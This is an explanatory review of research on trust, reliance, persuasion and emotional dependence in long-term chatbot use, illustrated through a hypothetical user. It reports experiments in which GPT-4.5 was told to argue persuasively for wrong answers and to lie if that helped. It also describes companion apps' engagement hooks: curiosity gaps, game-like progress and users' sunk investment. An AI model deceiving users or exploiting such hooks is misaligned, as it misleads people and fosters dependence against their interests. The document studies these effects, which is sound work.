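# Trust, Persuasion and Emotional Engagement in Long-Term Chatbot Use

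## What do trust, reliance, persuasion and emotional engagement mean here?

A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies on almost any subject. Many people now use the same chatbot daily for months, and some talk to it about their health, relationships and fears. Psychologists and computer scientists, some of them employed by the companies that build chatbots, study how this repeated use affects people's trust, habits, opinions and feelings. Their results sometimes seem to conflict only because they use the same word for different things.

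A hypothetical office worker, Dana, asks ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas in January. In March she asks it to soften an angry email to a colleague and explains why she is angry. It fixes the email and adds a sympathetic line about her week. By autumn she is talking to it most evenings about her manager, her sleep and her marriage, though she never went looking for a confidant. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people commonly arrive at AI emotional support this way, and compares the process to a friendship that grows between colleagues. Part of its evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. But those people already have a bond with an AI, so the analysis can't show how many people who start with spreadsheet questions end up like Dana.

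### Dana's year, term by term

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a chatbot's output or turning to it for help. Dana relies on the chatbot when she pastes its formula into the budget, or when she opens it at eleven at night because she cannot sleep, whatever she says about trusting it. Trust is a belief or feeling, her willingness to depend on the chatbot when a mistake would have consequences for her. She can have either without the other. She may doubt a formula but use it anyway because checking would take half an hour. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people frequently followed wrong recommendations when judging them took extra mental effort. She may also trust the chatbot on tax law but never have a tax question. Calibration is how closely her trust or reliance follows the chatbot's accuracy.

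Polling offers weak evidence that some people also rely on chatbots for emotional support without trusting them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. Younger adults are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of those under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23% said the reverse. However, the question was about users in general, and the young people who saw more harm than help may mostly be ones who never confide in a chatbot.

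Persuasion is a change in belief, attitude or choice that the chatbot's words cause. If Dana confronts her manager because the chatbot talked her into it, it persuaded her. If she had already decided and only wanted help with the wording, she relied on it and nothing more. Nor does liking a chatbot guarantee that its advice will land. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, meaning that chance decided who got which version of the chatbot, so that differences between the groups can be put down to the versions. For five days, 992 people talked about relationships with a chatbot that had no personal information about them, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that had a profile from a questionnaire. After the first session people felt equally close to all three. They were less ready to take the advice of the two personalised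 ones, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. (The version with memory had nothing to remember yet on day one, so its instructions to personalise may have changed how it talked.)

Engagement is how much a person uses the chatbot, measured in minutes, messages, sessions or return visits. Emotional engagement is the feeling they bring to the conversation or get from it, such as warmth, closeness or excitement. An afternoon of spreadsheet work involves a lot of engagement but almost no emotional engagement, while a five-minute chat after a funeral could be brief but emotionally intense. Attachment is a felt bond with the chatbot, such that the person would be sad if the company retired the model. Emotional dependence goes further, in that the person needs the chatbot to feel well and is distressed by its absence.

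Attachment can grow without dependence, at least for a while. In a 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, working through social and emotional scenarios, while 60 others carried on as usual. Suh and colleagues, who later followed up the same people, report that attachment and perceived empathy rose among the daily users but that self-reported dependence did not measurably rise in either group. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest increase. Habits can also form with little emotional bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

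### Two kinds of trust

Dana trusts the formulas and the late-night conversations for different reasons. Cognitive trust comes from judging the chatbot competent and reliable. Affective trust, which some papers call emotional trust, comes from feeling cared for by the chatbot or close to it. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024), which presents a questionnaire to measure both, takes the distinction from research on relationships between people. In that research, cognitive trust tends to form quickly, and affective trust builds on it. Affective trust also survives short-term problems and errors better.

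If trust in chatbots works the same way, a run of bad formulas would lower Dana's confidence in the chatbot's competence but might not change her sense that it is on her side. She could then keep taking its advice about her marriage because of that feeling, without a record of accuracy to support it. This is an extrapolation from colleagues and customers to software. The two kinds of trust are also hard to separate in practice. When Shang and colleagues had 151 people rate written scenarios about human and AI agents, the two correlated at 0.78. Researchers also disagree about whether a system's perceived benevolence counts as affective or cognitive trust.

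### How common emotional use is

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026). Results from other surveys vary widely, largely because their questions and respondents differ. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports a UK AI Security Institute poll of 2,000 people in which 33% had used AI for "emotional purposes" in the past year, a looser phrase than Pew's. In the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports that 29.3% of 584 AI users in Israel had sought emotional support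 or help with coping at least once, as had 47% of those in severe distress. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 students surveyed in England had used chatbots for that purpose.

Much of this happens on general assistants rather than on companion apps, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. In the Pew survey, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 20.2% of respondents had tried an AI companion. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily, or about 1.5% of the whole sample. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at roughly 3% of all interactions on assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. That is a small share of a very large total,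 and it may be an undercount. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes the more common case on a general assistant as a user who discloses a health worry or a religious question while asking for something else. Anyone sorting conversations by their main purpose would have classed Dana's email in March as an editing request.

### One evening, several weeks, a year

Researchers can study Dana's chatbot use over a single session, over weeks, or over months and years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as an uninterrupted period of conversation, which may last minutes or hours. In a single session, the chatbot can change her mind about something or calm her down. Over weeks of daily use, she can get familiar with it, settle into a routine and perhaps form a bond. Over months or years, her life also changes, along with what she wants from the chatbot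 and who else she talks to.

The spacing of conversations provides information that is missing from their text. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity about the topic if it happens within one conversation, but may point to a more serious problem if the same remarks are spread over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is about the same. A safety test that covers one conversation at a time would miss the difference.

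Most experiments on persuasion or trust have been short, and a single session can understate later effects because the participant and the chatbot have not interacted before. In the DeepMind trial, felt closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, on a scale where the average was a little above 4. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose, as did people's readiness to act on the advice, whichever version of the chatbot they had. Researchers who stopped after day one would also have misjudged personalisation, because the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile began well behind on taking advice but had closed about half the gap by day five. Everyone in the trial kept talking to a chatbot, so without a group that did something else, Akbulut and colleagues cannot show how much of the rise came from the conversations and how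 much from other causes, such as answering the same questions five days running.

Short experiments can also overstate effects. Participants are paid to focus on a topic somebody else picked, and they leave before they have learned the chatbot's faults or grown bored with it. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, summarised in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks, for five minutes each time. Their liking for the chatbot and their self-disclosure both fell, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. That chatbot predates ChatGPT and was surely less interesting to talk to, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems. The general worry still applies, because a first conversation with any chatbot is partly a novelty, which wears off.

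Assigning people to use a chatbot can distort a trial's results in either direction. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the advantage of AI support depends on people having chosen it. Dana chose to use a chatbot, but most trial participants did not, so a trial may miss part of what draws voluntary users in.

Longer studies fix some of this. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work that treats four weeks as the minimum for detecting nonlinear change, and several recent trials lasted about that long. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, spent four weeks testing relationship-seeking AI, meaning chatbots that show personality and signal that they care about the bond. In a trial by Shi and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues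 with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Almost nothing changed among those assigned non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and the participants followed daily prompts sent by email. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that a month of spreadsheet questions alone would have barely changed whom Dana chose to confide in.

There is little evidence covering a full year. In August 2025, Suh and colleagues again surveyed 114 of the 149 people from the five-week experiment and measured problematic use, which they define as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024 had more problematic use a year later, even when their motives were practical, such as finding information or learning, as in Dana's case. Emotional use explained more of this link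 than frequency of use did, with paths of 0.32 and 0.10 in the statistical model. However, the study measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so it cannot show which came first. The scale for problematic use also includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which overlaps with emotional use. Serious problems were rare, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

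The 35 people who did not come back were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Long studies tend to lose participants, and this one disproportionately lost the people one would worry about most. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. Company logs avoid this problem because they record ordinary use, but they cannot establish causes, and the companies keep most of them private.

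Researchers repeatedly propose three reasons, apart from usefulness, why people like Dana keep coming back: curiosity, a sense of progress, and investment. Curiosity can be about the technology itself, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists with enjoyment as the most common reason among 404 regular companion users. It can also take the form of a curiosity gap, the pull a person feels on learning that information is being held back. A sense of progress is the feeling of getting somewhere with a problem or moving up a level, and *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) documents widespread game-like features in five popular companion apps. Investment includes the hours Dana has already spent and the confidences Dana has shared, which, together with the chatbot's stored memory of them, could make starting again with anyone else feel like a loss.

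## How are trust and attachment measured over weeks of use?

To find out what keeps Dana coming back, researchers have to track her trust and attachment from week to week, but they cannot observe either directly. They can ask her about them, watch whether she takes the chatbot's advice, analyse her conversations, or have her describe the experience in her own words. Each method misses something, and two methods can produce conflicting results for the same person.

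### Questionnaires

The trust questionnaire by Shang and colleagues has 27 pairs of opposite words, and the person marks where the chatbot falls between the words in each pair. Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust, such as unreliable–reliable, incompetent–competent and dishonest–honest. Nine measure affective trust, such as apathetic–empathetic, ignoring–caring and impatient–patient. In January Dana might put ChatGPT close to "competent" but far from "caring", and by autumn close to both.

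Shang and colleagues took 56 adjectives from older research on trust in people and technology and reduced them to 33 pairs of opposites. After 151 people used these pairs to rate agents in written scenarios, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which identifies questions whose answers rise and fall together. The pairs formed two groups, cognitive trust and affective trust. The researchers dropped six pairs that did not fit clearly into either group, including malicious–benevolent and insincere–sincere. Answers within each group were extremely consistent, at 0.98 for cognitive trust and 0.96 for affective trust on a measure where 1 is perfect. Consistency that high usually means some of the questions are near-duplicates, which would be tedious to answer every week.

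Two further studies tested the finished questionnaire. In one, 44 people looked at screenshots of two chatbots replying to a lonely user, one warmly and one coldly. On seven-point scales, the warm chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust and 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. Warmth may make a chatbot seem more competent, or the questionnaire may not fully separate the two kinds of trust. In the other study, 168 people read conversations with a chatbot that was competent or incompetent, and warm or cold. Warmth raised overall trust in the incompetent chatbot but had little effect on trust in the competent one. If long-term use works the same way, Dana's fondness for the chatbot would affect trust most when its answers are bad.

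However, all participants in these studies rated scenarios or conversations they had only read. The questionnaire can evidently detect differences between described chatbots, but it is unknown whether it can track changes in one person's trust over months.

The 28-day ChatGPT trial with 981 participants used a shorter trust questionnaire, with five questions on each kind of trust. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. But they analysed trust from a questionnaire given at the end, so the result cannot show whether the trust or the dependence came first. They measured four other things repeatedly:

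| Measure | Questions | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 8 | "There is no one I can turn to." | 1 (never) to 4 (often) |
| Socialisation | 6 | How many friends the person could call on for help | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) |
| Emotional dependence | 5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |
| Problematic use | 11 | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |

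The two scales about the chatbot have problems in a general sample. After the first week, the average was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, so most people disagreed with nearly every item. Averages that low have almost no room to fall, and they would barely move if a handful of people got much worse. Fang and colleagues also first measured both scales at the end of week one, so any bond that formed in the first few days is part of the baseline and does not show up as change.

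Some of the wording also builds in a correlation between time spent and problematic use. The problematic-use scale includes items about spending more and more time on the chatbot and spending too much time on it, so people who use it longer will tend to score higher even if they are happy with how they use it. Another item is about deceiving family, friends or therapists about the amount of use, and someone who has done so may not be candid with researchers either.

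### Advice-taking tasks

Researchers can observe reliance without asking anyone how they feel. In a typical task, a person answers a question, sees the chatbot's answer and then answers again. If the answers are numbers, the researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Dana guesses that a project will take 40 hours, the chatbot says 80, and she settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30/40 = 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way towards the chatbot's answer. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it in full. The measure is undefined if her first guess is also 80, because the denominator is zero. When the two answers are close, a small change can produce a large value. If she starts at 79 and ends at 82, the result is 3, though she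 hardly changed her estimate.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers measure reliance by how often people switch to the chatbot's answer after first disagreeing with it. If Dana at first disagrees with the chatbot on 20 questions and switches to its answer on 12, her switch rate is 60%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used this kind of measure to track reliance over repeated rounds of advice and found limited evidence that reliance increased.

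We can't tell from either number whether Dana was right to listen. A weight of 0.75 served her well if the project took 75 hours and badly if it took 45. To measure calibration, researchers need to use questions with known answers and vary how often the chatbot gets them right. We also can't tell from these numbers why she listened. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload or explore what the system can do, so a rise in reliance is weak evidence of a rise in trust.

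By autumn, many of Dana's questions have no known answer. Nobody can score the chatbot's advice about her marriage as correct or incorrect, and researchers can't watch whether she follows it, so they mostly have to ask her. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Those reports may be accurate, but people can also misremember or credit the chatbot with something they were going to do anyway.

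How much people like advice can also be a poor guide to how much it affects them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants liked the AI's advice better than a human's, but neither kind changed what they did when their choices carried an incentive. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ significantly either, averaging 82.7 after AI advice, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 after none.

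There are behavioural measures of attachment too, such as whether people choose to say goodbye to the chatbot when a study ends.

### Conversation logs

Companies hold records of millions of conversations that took place outside any study. No research team could read them all, and users would not want one to. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale attempt to get around this, a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers used a language model as an automated classifier. It received a conversation and a written question about it, and answered yes, no or unsure.

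The 25 classifiers were arranged in two layers. Five checked a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these was positive, the researchers ran the more specific classifiers linked to it. Some of those covered the user's behavior, such as whether the user seeks comfort or would rather talk to the chatbot than to people. Others covered the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it calls the user "honey". The researchers instructed the model to ignore fiction that the user had asked for help with, since someone writing a novel about a lonely widower may not be lonely.

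OpenAI ran these classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, producing about 36 million classifications. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. One group was a random sample of voice users, and the other was "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Once people qualified as power users, they stayed in that group for the rest of the study. OpenAI also collected 4,076 survey responses through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website.

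To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The system kept only the classifiers' labels and attached them to an internal user number, so that the researchers could follow the same user over time. But they could not go back to a surprising case to see what had happened.

The researchers checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples, and then against survey answers from about 400 power users who held most of their conversations in English. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, particularly the ones for affection and for seeking support. This suggests that the labels have some validity, but it doesn't show how often any single label is wrong. People who answer a pop-up survey may also be unusual.

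The main finding was that emotional use is concentrated in a small group. Among roughly 6,000 English-speaking power users, most triggered a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. All 6,000 were among the heaviest voice users, so emotional conversation is probably even rarer among ChatGPT users as a whole. A researcher who sampled a few hundred ordinary users could easily miss it.

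Phang and colleagues also drew a trend line of the share of conversations with emotional content for each power user active on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small number rose. The logs don't show whether a rise occurred because the user grew attached to the chatbot or for another reason, such as losing a job. Some of the downward slopes may be due to how users were selected, because they qualified on an exceptionally heavy day and later days were likely to be more typical.

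Long conversations create a further difficulty. When the researchers applied the classifiers message by message, as they did in the accompanying trial, one positive message was enough to mark the whole conversation. Imagine a classifier that is wrong about 1% of messages. In a conversation of 10 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%, but in a conversation of 100 messages it is 63%. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they were not. To correct for this, Phang and colleagues calculated how likely a fixed number of messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would be to include a positive one. With N messages, m of them positive, and a draw of K:

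adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. If one message out of 20 is positive and 10 are drawn, the score is 0.5, whereas the original method would have given 1. The correction somewhat lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern remained.

OpenAI's classifiers flag emotional content, which is often harmless. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the point at which emotional reliance becomes a problem. For factual advice, that point is fairly clear, because a person who accepts a wrong answer has relied too much. Comfort can't be judged right or wrong in the same way, so they define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They listed 14 behaviours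 that might indicate it and, separately, 35 harms, to test whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

They then applied both lists to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, leaving out histories that were purely fictional role-play. Three to five people coded each history independently, and a label counted if most of them agreed. Their agreement before discussion was reasonably good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The messages that showed a listed behaviour were again concentrated, with 61% of them in five histories.

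The 63.2% includes a lot of ordinary behaviour. The most widespread item on the list was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which covers asking the chatbot for stories about its "life as a spy". The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Companion apps are meant for both. The behaviours closest to the researchers' own definition were much rarer. Users dismissed the need to talk to other people five times, and coders identified a compulsive return to the chatbot once.

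The links between the two lists are hard to interpret, partly because the lists overlap. "Emotional dependence" is one of the behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms, so some co-occurrence is guaranteed. Other labels are debatable. When a chatbot encouraged one woman to see a therapist, she replied that she was starting to hate herself and couldn't afford one. Nguyen and colleagues report this among the harms, though many people would want a chatbot to suggest therapy. The data also contain less long-term use than one might expect. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show anyone's reliance growing.

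Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. For 12 of them, at least one combination of model and instructions met the researchers' standard for detection. The other two were the rare behaviours just mentioned, which had hardly any examples. But the test was easier than real use would be, because one in five test messages showed the behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. In a test like this one, about 82% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of messages showed the behaviour, which is closer to the rate for several behaviours in the full data, about 15% would be correct. A company that used such a detector to decide whom to interrupt with a warning would mostly interrupt the wrong people. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns instead of single messages,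 which should reduce the problem.

Some researchers apply the same technique to trust. Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues* describes VizTrust, a tool that uses several language models to rate a user's trust after every turn of a conversation, on competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability. These ratings could show which reply damaged trust, whereas a survey at the end gives one overall rating. But the ratings rely only on the user's words, and a user might type "great, thanks" and then ignore the advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation records show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

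### Diaries and interviews

Diaries and interviews can fill some of these gaps. In a diary study, people write a few lines or answer a few questions each day, while the experience is still fresh. In a simple version of this, participants in the ChatGPT trial rated their mood before and after each daily session. A fuller diary could also record what else happened that day. If Dana's conversations turned darker in October, her diary might show that her manager had given her a bad review, which would appear in the chatbot's logs only if she mentioned it. Fang and colleagues did not record where or when people used the chatbot, but they suspect this matters, since people can type about private things in public places where they wouldn't say them aloud.

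Interviews are better than questionnaires for finding out why people feel as they do. A questionnaire can show that Dana would miss the chatbot, but probably only an interview would reveal that she would miss having somewhere to complain without being judged. Interviews also turn up things the researchers didn't think to ask about. But the samples are small, people volunteer because they have something to say, and they reconstruct months of gradual change from memory. Diaries rely less on memory, but writing every night about how much you depend on a chatbot may change how you use it.

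### Following the same people over time

A single measurement can't distinguish someone who has become attached from someone who was attached all along. Researchers therefore measure the same people repeatedly, ideally starting before they have used the chatbot. People's answers may also change for other reasons, such as being lonelier in January than in June or getting used to the questions. Randomly assigning people to groups helps separate these changes from the chatbot's effects, because the season and the questionnaire affect every group equally.

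The ChatGPT trial assigned people to one of nine groups. Each combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant liked). The results allow comparisons between these versions, but they can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because every group used one.

To analyse repeated measurements, researchers often use a growth model. A basic one looks like this:

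score = b₀ + b₁ × treatment + b₂ × week + b₃ × (treatment × week) + person + error

Suppose a trial gives half its participants a warm chatbot (treatment = 1) and half a plain one (treatment = 0), and measures attachment on a seven-point scale from week 0 to week 4. The plain group's average score at week 0 is b₀. The gap between the groups at week 0 is b₁, which should be close to zero if participants were assigned at random. The plain group's change per week is b₂. The "person" term accounts for some people giving higher scores than others throughout, and "error" covers whatever is left.

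The interaction coefficient, b₃, is usually the one that matters. It is the extra change per week in the group with the warm chatbot. If b₀ is 2, b₁ is 0, b₂ is 0.1 and b₃ is 0.2, attachment to the plain chatbot rises by 0.1 points a week and reaches 2.4 by week 4, while attachment to the warm one rises by 0.3 points a week and reaches 3.2. Comparing only the groups' averages over the whole period would give a gap of 0.4 points, but would not show that the gap began at zero and was still widening when the study ended.

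In this version of the model, change follows a straight line. If attachment rose sharply in the first week and then faded as the novelty wore off, the fitted line could be nearly flat. Researchers can add a curve, but estimating it takes more than the two measurements in a before-and-after study. Fang and colleagues measured people every week and ran a model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but the results they emphasise come from a simpler comparison of week four with the starting values, which leaves out any changes in between.

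### What can go wrong

Minutes of use are easy to collect but can be misinterpreted. Dana might spend an hour with the chatbot because it is helping her write a formal complaint, or because she can't stop going over the same argument with her husband. In the ChatGPT trial, people spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version and 6.16 with the expressive voice. They may have enjoyed the voice more, but the extra time is not evidence that they benefited more from it.

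The researchers had to estimate time spent in text chats from the gaps between messages. They counted a gap in full if it was under a minute and otherwise counted 15 seconds, so someone who spent three minutes typing a painful message would be credited with 15 seconds. This method probably undercounts time spent in conversations where people confide, and it may explain some of the difference between text and voice.

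Self-reports and logs can also identify different people as dependent. In the trial, conversations on non-personal topics contained little emotional language. Yet among heavy users, those assigned such topics reported more emotional dependence than those who could talk about anything. A company that searched its logs for affection and distress would have missed them. Perhaps people can come to need a chatbot through practical help alone. Or perhaps they read a statement like "I always need the chatbot to be available" as being about getting work done, in which case the questionnaire overstated their emotional dependence.

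Dropout was heavy too, with only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial (39%) finishing it. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row or exchanged very few messages, among other reasons. These rules make sense for studying regular use, but they also remove anyone who stopped because the chatbot bored or upset them. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not be by the end. If most people who dislike a dull version quit, it will look better liked than it was. The nine groups finished at fairly similar sizes, with an average of 109 people and a minimum of 99. This is mildly reassuring, though groups of equal size can still have lost different kinds of people.

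Participants who stayed in the study earned $100 for using a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.32 minutes, so most were evidently doing what the study required and then stopping. Phang and colleagues expect that assigning topics and voices dampened emotional use, and their own data support this. In a separate sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. That difference did not clearly appear when participants were randomly assigned to voice or text. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

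Heavy use may be a cause of loneliness, a result of it, or both. In the trial, people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (correlation −0.09), and people who used it more had a larger decline in socialising (correlation −0.22, or about 5% of the variation between people). Both findings fit a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to the chatbot and become more isolated, but the people who socialised least at the start tended to socialise a little more by the end, which is the opposite of what such a circle would produce. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as a possible reason. Someone who joins a study during an unusually solitary week will probably have a more typical one later, whatever the chatbot does.

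Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, but they chose how long to use it beyond the five-minute minimum, so random assignment can't show whether heavier use caused people to see friends less. A breakup in week two, for example, could have made someone both talk to the chatbot more and see friends less. To test whether use itself has this effect, researchers would have to assign different amounts of it, for instance by capping some people at ten minutes a day and encouraging others to talk for an hour.

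## Does trust in a chatbot follow its accuracy?

People with well-calibrated trust rely on a chatbot for things it gets right and stop when it starts getting them wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Cameron Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether people do this, in four experiments.

### Advisors with good and bad records

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It falls, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test got this right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, by text with "an advisor", and answered again after each conversation.

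The advisor in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and to lie if that helped. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people switched to its answer in the fifth conversation.

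| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback after each answer | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
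| 4 | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after every conversation. They followed the advisor with the perfect record most, but 61% still sided with the one that had just been wrong four times in a row. They felt least sure about the last question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave no feedback, and the advisor's record made no difference.

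Experiment 3 made it harder for the advisor to persuade people. On the last question, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer, although the participant had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The researchers also randomly assigned the 420 students to get feedback or not. With feedback, people followed the previously helpful advisor 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful advisor 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

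The 67% is good calibration in one sense, because these people had learned that the advisor was usually right. But they also gave up a correct answer they were nearly certain of. Dana can use a chatbot's good record to estimate how often it will make a mistake, but not to identify which answer is wrong. She may be least likely to check after months of formulas that worked.

Some participants in Experiment 3 got only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer, with no reasons. Across all groups, hints persuaded people 17% of the time and conversations 42%, but feedback had a broadly similar effect on both. People may have learned whether a source was worth following without forming any relationship with it.

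In Experiment 4, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Those totals include cases where they agreed with the advisor from the start, but when they disagreed on the first question, the AI still led by 83% to 50%. Only the AI gained much influence from a good record. However, the human advisors had just taken the same quiz and were arguing for randomly assigned answers. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would weigh a chatbot against a doctor or a well-informed friend.

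### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the advisor was high from the first conversation and fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to start out wary and to defer to the advisor once it had proved itself. In Experiment 1, the share of people who switched to the always-wrong advisor's answer when they disagreed fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, no group showed a clear trend. A good record may still increase reliance. In Experiment 4, the AI's success rate rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% after four correct answers, which could be chance. A comparison that better matched how often the AI was arguing for the truth gave a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

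People also noticed some errors without becoming more wary. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially disagreed with but only 48% of the false ones, so they evidently saw through some bad arguments. Yet by the last conversation they followed the unhelpful advisor as readily as others followed the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Even with feedback, people's actions did not match their stated opinions. In Experiment 1, people rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong advisor in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, although most had just followed its advice.

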